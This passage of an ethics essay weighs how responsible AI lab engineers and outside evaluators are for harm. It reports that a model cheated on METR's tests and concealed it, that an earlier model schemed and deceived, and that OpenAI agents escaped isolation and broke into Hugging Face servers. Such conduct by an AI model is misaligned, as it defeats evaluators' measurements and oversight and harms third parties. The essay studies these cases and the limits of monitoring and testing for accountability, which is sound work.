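An engineer can also know a good deal about the model in advance. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Meta's forecast of its largest model's score on a science test was only slightly too low. But OpenAI also said that some abilities remain hard to predict. So an engineer may not know whether the next model could help someone make a weapon, but can hardly claim surprise that it is more capable than the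 last one.

An engineer's contribution to a training run is hard to reverse. While the run is under way, the lab's leaders can stop it and delete the checkpoints. Once the model exists, anyone who obtains a copy can make more. Meta published Llama 3 for anyone to download, so it cannot recall the model. A lab that keeps its model on its own computers can still withdraw it, but the engineer who helped to train it usually has no say in that decision.

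Shared intent is the hardest to judge from the job alone. An engineer can keep a cluster running without having any view about what people do with the model. But these engineers notice failures and fix them, like Lepora and Goodin's assistant who has made her boss's scheme her own, so they have plainly adopted the aim of finishing the run. That does not mean they share the aims of anyone who later misuses the model, or even their employer's wish to build superintelligence. One engineer may enjoy solving technical problems, while another may want the lab to build superintelligence first.

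### 80,000 Hours' ranking and the objections to it

80,000 Hours ranks technical work by how much it speeds up progress towards AI that would transform the world. It puts scaling first, which means training larger models with more computing power and data, though it thinks better algorithms and data may also matter a great deal. It ranks fine-tuning and building applications lower because they have less effect on how capable the next generation of models will be.

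Although scaling comes first for its effect on progress, the charity groups jobs differently when it advises people on which to take. It recommends some roles in safety research, governance and information security. It suggests avoiding most others unless you trust the company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them. This caution applies equally to engineering jobs that make models more powerful and to jobs in sales, marketing, communications and human resources.

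Two people on the same infrastructure team can fall on different sides of this division. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is good no matter how responsible the company is, so it would encourage an engineer to secure the cluster but discourage one from speeding it up. This distinction is still too simple, because safety researchers also run their experiments on the lab's chips and lose time when those chips fail.

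The low rank for later refinement fitted the evidence when 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its advice, in August 2024. OpenAI had found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that later training with human feedback made no difference, on average, to its multiple-choice scores. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This stage now poses its own problems for infrastructure engineers. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents a system for recovering from hardware failures during reinforcement learning. The system reached 80% effective training time on one mathematics task, but the test used a small model, so it is weak evidence of how much capability the stage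 adds at a frontier lab. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that work after pretraining does little to advance AI.

80,000 Hours itself gives another reason for doubt. Training with human feedback is widely considered a safety technique because it makes models easier to control. But the charity notes that it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful, so the same work can both reduce the danger and bring it closer.

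Some people object that one engineer's effect on progress is too small to rank. The charity 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it, and published eleven replies in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to progress. The respondent thought the experience could be worth far more to safety later.

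This wrongly treats all researchers as equally influential. GPT-4's credits list 24 people for "babysitting" its main pretraining, and a good engineer on such a team has much more influence over frontier AI than a typical conference author. Whether someone else would have done the job as well is a separate question. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument that someone else would have, because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but it does not reject the argument outright.

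Others object that speeding up an unusually responsible lab could make the world safer by keeping it ahead of careless ones. 80,000 Hours accepts that this is possible, so its advice depends on trust in the company. The engineer still has to judge whether the company deserves that trust. Carlsmith and Zarkesh disagree on this question, and the ranking can't be used to settle it.

The ranking also measures influence on progress, but blame depends on more than that. Two engineers who each speed up a run by five days are not equally to blame if one has spent months trying to find out whether the lab is safe and the other has avoided the question.

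### The excuse of distance

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

They disagreed about who was responsible. A researcher working on general methods compared himself to someone who makes "pipe making equipment" when a buyer uses the pipe for gun barrels. He said he did not know how he could stop that "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who assembled translation software from existing parts did not accept full responsibility for the parts, and thought that the client who put the system into service was ultimately responsible for it. A technical lead who worked closer to the users, at a company that built virtual reality services for defence clients, was glad that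 programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. Nobody could build a training cluster if they had to understand every line of its code. But engineers who work this way also learn to treat whatever is outside their own part as irrelevant, including the people the finished product may hurt.

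The pipe-maker's excuse is weaker for a cluster engineer than for the researcher who offered it. The researcher published a method that strangers could apply to almost anything. The engineer works for the company that will release the model, and knows which model the cluster is training and roughly how capable it will be. The people who test and sell it may work in the same building. Widder and Nafus mostly studied chains of separate organisations, where finding out what happens next can mean tracing thousands of unknown users. Inside a lab, the engineer may only need to email a colleague, though secrecy between teams can make an answer harder to get.

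The excuse still has some force, because the model is a general tool and the engineer can't foresee every use of it. But an engineer can make misuse harder without being able to prevent it. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said his team removed parts of a face-detection tool that would have made it too easy to identify individuals. Determined users could still have trained their own system, but it would have taken more effort. Widder and Nafus recommend asking what a technology makes easier or harder, instead of whether its maker has full control, and the answer to that question is a matter of degree, as centrality is.

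### The excuse of the role

Engineers can also say that they do what their role requires and that judging the company is not part of it. Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie reject this argument in *Excuses, excuses* (2025). Drawing on the philosophers Arthur Applbaum and Alasdair MacIntyre, they argue that AI developers are central to the business but that companies, without justification, do not treat them as people with their own moral judgment.

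Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) asks whether a professional role can permit what would otherwise be wrong. His extreme example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and later beheaded him for the Revolution. Sanson could say he was faithful to his profession throughout. Applbaum thinks this is usually not enough, because an act does not become permissible just because an institution has made it someone's job.

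MacIntyre's example in *Social Structures and Their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999) is closer to the cluster engineer's work. J schedules trains in wartime Germany. His superiors once told him to attend to the timetable and not to what the trains carried, and this became his habit. Later the trains carried Jews to the extermination camps. J says afterwards that he did not know this and that it was not his job to know. MacIntyre still holds him responsible, because J had helped make himself someone who didn't ask what the trains carried.

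An engineer who schedules training jobs is not helping to commit genocide, and no lab intends anything like it. But the engineer has less excuse for ignorance than J, because the heads of the leading labs have said publicly that their product might cause human extinction.

Developers rarely think as narrowly as J did. *Excuses, excuses* cites studies in which developers saw themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lacked a strong professional community to examine their choices and often worked in places that discouraged them from acting on their views. Griffin (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, also faults narrow technical work, too little time for reflection, and rewards for profit and prestige. These conditions may reduce an engineer's blame, but they do not remove it for someone who can see them and could find work elsewhere.

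In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin proposes that companies or their chief executives should be legally liable, while developers should have to account for their own choices. Griffin thinks fears of a robot apocalypse are overblown and is concerned instead with harms such as the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly flagged families as likely fraudsters. By this reasoning, engineers who do not believe in the catastrophic risks still have choices to account for.

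Griffin says that developers who object can quit, become whistleblowers, or quietly do a bad job. The last option has occasionally worked. A developer told Widder and Nafus that her team kept putting off a project to track garment workers' movements until the client gave up. Stalling like this would be much harder on a training cluster, where colleagues measure lost time closely.

The best defence of the role is that people have to rely on one another. A hospital electrician is not expected to review every operation, because they can reasonably assume that surgeons and regulators are doing their jobs. A cluster engineer can likewise rely on the people who test the model and decide whether to release it, as long as those people exist, know enough, and have the power to say no. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that sharing the work among many teams and companies can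 create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. An engineer can guard against this by asking who is able to halt a run or a release, and whether they have ever done so. A good answer gives the engineer a fair defence against the charge of helping people to misuse the model. The defence is weaker if the wrong is the race to build such models at all, because testers who examine a finished model cannot undo the run that produced it.

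## External evaluators: does testing a model delay its release or help it through?

Engineers who trust testers to catch a dangerous model are relying on people who may have no power to stop its release. Supporters think outside testers restrain the labs. Critics think they help the labs, because a test that can't stop a release may still make it look responsible. The wrong at issue is releasing a model that the lab knew, or should have known, was too dangerous.

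### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest and most capable model. METR (2026) had remote access to the final version and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding tool and answered a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

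METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On some tasks, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

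The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the widest interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success probably overestimates the model, because finding the answer is not the same skill as writing the program. Leaving the cheating out removes several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

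METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own main test did not establish it. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was judging.

METR also noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and took some comfort from this, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring catches such clumsy misconduct, it would probably catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to hide it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor. As Transformer pointed out, Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or noticed them and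 kept quiet. Each interpretation is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what behaviour would have counted against releasing the model. A very long time horizon might have done so, but METR could not measure that reliably.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. METR said the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone at their request. It also warned that readers should not treat the test as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

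OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview and said it would keep testing before a wider release. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July, which was 13 days after METR's summary appeared. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards to match.

OpenAI disclosed the cheating in its system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a model. It also estimated that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model on long tasks, though Transformer noted that companies sell such agents on the promise that nobody needs to supervise them. METR had not recommended for or against release. METR's findings may have contributed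 to the preview, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### The case that testing helps the labs

Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligence argue that outside evaluation does more harm than good. They say its supporters are counting on regulators to demand audits and act on bad results. Without such regulators, they argue, testers give their findings to companies that can ignore them, and the work uses money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding rules.

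Critics also argue that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, they think companies should have to show that their work is safe. Evaluators instead assume that a company may go ahead unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though they admit that their tests cannot certify a model as safe.

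The third complaint is that testers depend on the labs, which decide who gets access, when, and on what terms of secrecy. Several senior evaluators used to work at labs, and others may hope to. One reader of Buck's notes on third-party risk assessment, posted on the forum LessWrong, wrote that a tester who stays silent to keep access is "kind of complicit". The reader compared that tester to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about Enron's books because Enron was too big a client to lose.

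The companies' own descriptions of outside testing give the critics some support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents the tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects such tests to help "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". A test can do that honestly, but a company that commissions one for that purpose is hoping for a particular result.

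The complaint about missing rules is partly out of date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what that means in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes labs' promises to add security and safeguards when tests suggest that a model is becoming dangerously capable. These are real commitments, but a lab usually interprets its own policy, and a law can mention testing without making a release depend on the result.

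Defenders of evaluation also argue that any law restricting dangerous models would need a way to identify them. If evaluators already have methods and staff, legislators can require companies to use them. This is a good reason to develop tests, but a weaker reason for evaluators to lend their names to each new release. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed that one of the best-known methods was not ready to support a legal limit.

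The burden of proof would fall on the public even if nobody tested AI models, because in most countries a company may sell a new product until the law forbids it. Test results can help the public make the case for restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Officials who had to rely on the labs' own reports would know less, though better information protects people only if governments act on it.

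### Publicity, and reports that prove too little

An alarming result can also be good publicity. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a finding that a model can plan, scheme or hack makes the model sound powerful. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature. People then see one frightening result after another, each followed by an uneventful release, and learn to ignore the results. Leicht supports evaluation, but wants results to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from not releasing a model to releasing it without limits.

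The GPT-5.6 case fits part of this. METR reported troubling behaviour without recommending anything, and the model came out two weeks later. But METR gave OpenAI little to advertise. It refused to endorse a time horizon of more than 270 hours, which would have made an impressive headline.

Other critics complain that labs' own test reports often present strong results and then declare the model safe without explaining what result would have changed the lab's mind. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model below its danger threshold. Scores also depend heavily on how a lab runs the test. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

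Outside reviewers can catch this kind of weakness. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said the evidence did not adequately support the claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR found too small, too coarse and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests.

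METR published this criticism of a company it depends on for access, which is evidence against the claim that testers are afraid to criticise the labs. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the report. But the review appeared in May, when people were already using the model, so it could improve the argument for the release but not delay it.

### What companies did after outside tests

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to count how often companies respond to outside tests. They examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model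 or developer and might amount to a credible hazard under the labs' own safety frameworks.

They then took the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk and checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific, proportionate response linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers did not do much better. They had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

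The 86% reflects only what companies have said in public, so it may include warnings they acted on. A lab that fixes a problem quietly, or credits its own staff for the fix, counts as not having responded, so the true response rate is likely higher than 14%. The study also leaves out anything that testers reported only in private, and a lab might find it easiest to fix a problem before anyone hears about it. But a fix that nobody outside can confirm does little to make a company accountable. The remaining 25 findings show that outside tests do sometimes change things, contrary to the critics' strongest claim that they never do.

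Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, according to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025. Anthropic released a later version. It said it had already identified the main cause of the behaviour independently and had since reduced the behaviour, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive.

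Testers can also change how a lab works without affecting a particular release. In 2026 two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported that they found several new ones. When the researchers began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said it now monitored every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

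Neither case shows a lab missing a planned release date because of what an outsider found. But a lab might delay a release for that reason without announcing it, and outsiders would find this effect of testing the hardest to see.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Testing a finished model may come too late to prevent some of the harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a model can do damage while a lab is using it internally, long before its public release. How dangerous a model is also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research adds that the problem behind OpenAI's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

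METR had already begun to examine companies as well as models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the labs had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

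Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Casper, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and direct communication with company boards. They also wanted labs to work with several evaluators and protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering findings. None of the five conditions would require a company to act on the findings.

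EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

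The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models had posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers about the removals, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

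OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for the arrangement.

| | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR inside Anthropic | Transluce inside OpenAI |
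|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Remote access to the finished model and its reasoning | "Employee-like", in the company's offices | Selected models and records, on site for six weeks |
| Publication | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI can ask for removals, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

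Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses. It can also take concerns directly to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this arrangement looked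 a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. Many safety researchers told NPR the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even Anthropic's version cannot work, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with ties that close would have to withdraw from an audit.

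The objection about staffing may fade, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a lab, unlike a bank, can remove the people who inspect it.

Moving into a lab therefore makes evaluators better informed but not much more independent. It also gives them more responsibility, because they may know what happened during training, which someone who tests only a finished model can't be expected to know. Suppose Transluce found that an internal-only model was deceiving the staff who used it. Transluce could tell OpenAI's executives and the safety committee but could not publish the result. If the executives and the committee did nothing, Transluce's staff would know about a danger they had agreed in advance not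 to reveal. Having reported it to people with the power to act would be a good defence the first time, but the defence would weaken if those people kept ignoring such reports.

### When a tester reduces the harm

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. A simple calculation shows that a test with too little influence can be worse than no test.

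Suppose a lab has built a model that is too dangerous to release, although nobody knows this yet. Without an outside test, there is an 80% chance that the lab will release it. If a tester finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 95%, because managers, customers and officials feel reassured. The test has a 60% chance of catching the danger. Let q be the chance that the lab releases the model even after a bad result. The overall chance of release is then:

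(0.4 × 0.95) + (0.6 × q) = 0.38 + 0.6q

Testing brings a dangerous model's chance of release below 80% only if q, the chance of release after a bad result, is below 70%. A bad result must therefore cut the chance of release by more than ten percentage points to make up for the false reassurance when the test misses the danger. If the test catches the danger only 30% of the time, q has to be below 45%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefit of getting safe models to people sooner. But whenever passing a test makes release more likely, a test that often misses danger is justified only if a bad result makes release much less likely. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, all of which make it easier to miss something.

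A tester is most likely to reduce harm if a bad result can stop the release, which lowers q. A law could ensure this. A lab could also commit before the test to delay the release if the model reaches a particular result, and let someone other than the product team decide whether it has.

It also helps if evaluators are free to publish. Ignoring a warning does a lab more harm when everyone can read it, and customers who know how little a test covered will be less reassured when a model passes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a report that a model is too dangerous to sell is too late if it comes out after the launch.

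Testers also need to be able to refuse. A tester who has had three days with a model and no access to its reasoning can decline to give an opinion, which denies the lab the reassurance. Refusing achieves less if the lab can find a more willing tester. Evaluators can make that harder by insisting on the same minimum terms, and METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

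METR only partly met these conditions when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It could refuse, and in effect did when it declined to endorse any of its three estimates. It could publish, but only with OpenAI's approval. Only OpenAI's own safety framework obliged the company to wait if the result was bad.

OpenAI would almost certainly have released the model without METR, so METR's contribution to any harm from the release has very low centrality. For the same reason, the test offered the public little protection. It seems to have neither delayed the release much nor helped it through much. The critics have a better case if the wrong is the race to build ever more powerful AI, because regular testing can make the race look supervised. METR tried to prevent that impression by telling readers in a footnote not to mistake its work for oversight.

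### Testers on the lab's payroll

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were done inside the labs. Some of the outside evaluations received funding from the developers whose models they tested. An outside evaluation can also be partly internal. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, while its own experts judge how serious the findings are and write the reports.

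An employee can catch a problem months before an outsider sees the model, and can retest after colleagues try to fix it. For a fault that arises during training, this is often more useful than a published report. Customers and officials also tend to discount a company's verdict on its own product, so a pass from an employee creates less false reassurance than one from METR.

But an employee usually needs permission to publish, may own shares that gain value from a successful launch, and could lose their job for refusing to sign off. If the lab hides a bad result, the employee may be one of the few people who could reveal it, as Victor DeNoble was at Philip Morris. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, offers some protection by forbidding large developers from punishing staff who assess catastrophic risks if those staff report a serious danger to the authorities.

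Employees can also get their managers to write down, before a test begins, what result would delay the release, which outsiders often can't do. This makes a bad result harder to explain away afterwards. If the lab refuses, its testers learn that their work may only be there to support a decision others have already made.

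## OpenAI's security test that led to a break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test by OpenAI caused harm directly, whereas critics usually accuse testers of making a dangerous model look respectable. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test's isolation failed, and the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, played a smaller part.

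The main break-in took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face found it first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI system had attacked the company, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed a problem on 19 July, when an alert about its own network led staff to begin stopping the test. Staff connected the test to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

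The agents, which were copies of the models working on separate tasks, ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into a program run by a customer of another company, Modal, and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests looked like hacking. OpenAI had reduced similar safeguards for its test.

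### Warnings before the break-in

In late May an OpenAI team saw agents getting online when they should not have been able to. On 26 June METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident. It fixed the problems it knew about, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. By 8 July agents were online again.

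OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. In its technical report, as Axios quotes it, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI instead wrote "should have", which admits a fault rather than just a missed opportunity.

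A more serious warning may have come in May, when thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. The European Commission was investigating the incident in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). If OpenAI's staff knew about the incident at the time, they could have foreseen the July break-in much more easily.

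OpenAI withdrew the research model from use, paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that not everyone knew in June who was responsible for stopping the test. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

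### Grading the people in the chain

OpenAI has not named the staff involved or said who approved the arrangements, so the grades below apply to roles and are based on what it has published.

| Role | Proximity | Essentiality | What they could foresee | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who wrote the benchmark | Distant | Low | Cheating, but hardly a break-in | None |
| Staff who ran the test | Closest | High | Cheating and attempts to get out | Probably, at any time |
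| Staff who built the isolation | Close | High | That it might have unknown flaws | Mainly before the test |
| Staff who watched for trouble | Close | High once the warnings began | More with each warning | Yes |
| Managers who approved the arrangements | One step further back | High | What might happen if the isolation failed | The most |

The benchmark, ExploitGym, is a published set of hacking tasks by outside academics. OpenAI could have used another hard benchmark, and the academics had no say in how it ran theirs. Some agents found the ExploitGym paper online and concluded from it that a correct answer would count only if they had found it by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, but many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had an answer that would pass. The academics' work helped prolong the break-in in a way they could not have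 foreseen, so on Lepora and Goodin's view it does not count against them.

The staff who started the test were much closer to the harm, because no other person had to do anything for it to happen. The thousands of choices the agents made in between shouldn't count as distance between the staff and the harm. If they did, people would be less responsible the less they could control their models. Similarly, a 2025 California law bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

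It is harder to say how much difference the missing safeguards made. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That suggests a centrality of about 0.99 for leaving them out. But a test involves many runs. Suppose 700 agents each had a 10% chance of breaking into something, and the usual set-up would have cut this to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of them did so would still be:

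1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

On these figures, a break-in was almost certain without the usual set-up and about 50% likely with it, so leaving out the set-up has a centrality of only about 0.5. The 10% figure is invented, and the agents were not independent, since they learned from one another. Even so, a safeguard that works well for one agent may not be enough for hundreds.

The people who built the isolation have a partial defence, because OpenAI had tested it and the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. But the test was meant to measure how well models find such flaws, so the people who built the isolation had reason to plan for it to fail.

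The staff on call had the clearest chance to stop the test on 27 June. They may have had to judge an ambiguous alert quickly, without knowing what another team had seen in May. A wrong decision in those conditions is easier to excuse than the decision to resume testing in July, after several warnings. The managers had the most power, because they could have required monitoring for every test and made sure that warnings reached the people who approved restarts. They could have asked who would notice an escape without predicting how the agents would manage it.

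### The defence that the test served safety

OpenAI says it runs tests like this to learn what its models can do and decide what safeguards they need before release, which is a good reason to test. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, so reducing refusals was part of the method. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) notes that the test was not intended to cause harm. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a break-in, so there was no shared intent.

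People whose work is meant to protect others still owe outsiders as much care as anyone else does, though. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in England where scientists studied the disease and a company made vaccines against it. The virus probably got out through leaky drains, and nearby farmers lost their cattle. The value of the work did not justify leaving the drains unrepaired. If anything, people who handle a virus because it is dangerous have less excuse for failing to anticipate the harm it could do.

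The defence also covers only some of what OpenAI left out. Monitoring a model's reasoning need not make it worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have measured the same abilities with the monitors on. It had already built such monitors and used them elsewhere. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The July version might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from its investigation. But even a worse monitor would have given staff another chance to step in.

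The choice of tasks raises a similar problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. A test of the limits of a model's ability has to include tasks that earlier models failed. But OpenAI also let the agents work on them for a very long time, and found afterwards that the agents rarely gave up. Limiting their effort would have meant losing some useful information about what a persistent attacker could do, but that would have been a reasonable tradeoff when nobody was reading the agents' reasoning.

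### Negligence and complicity

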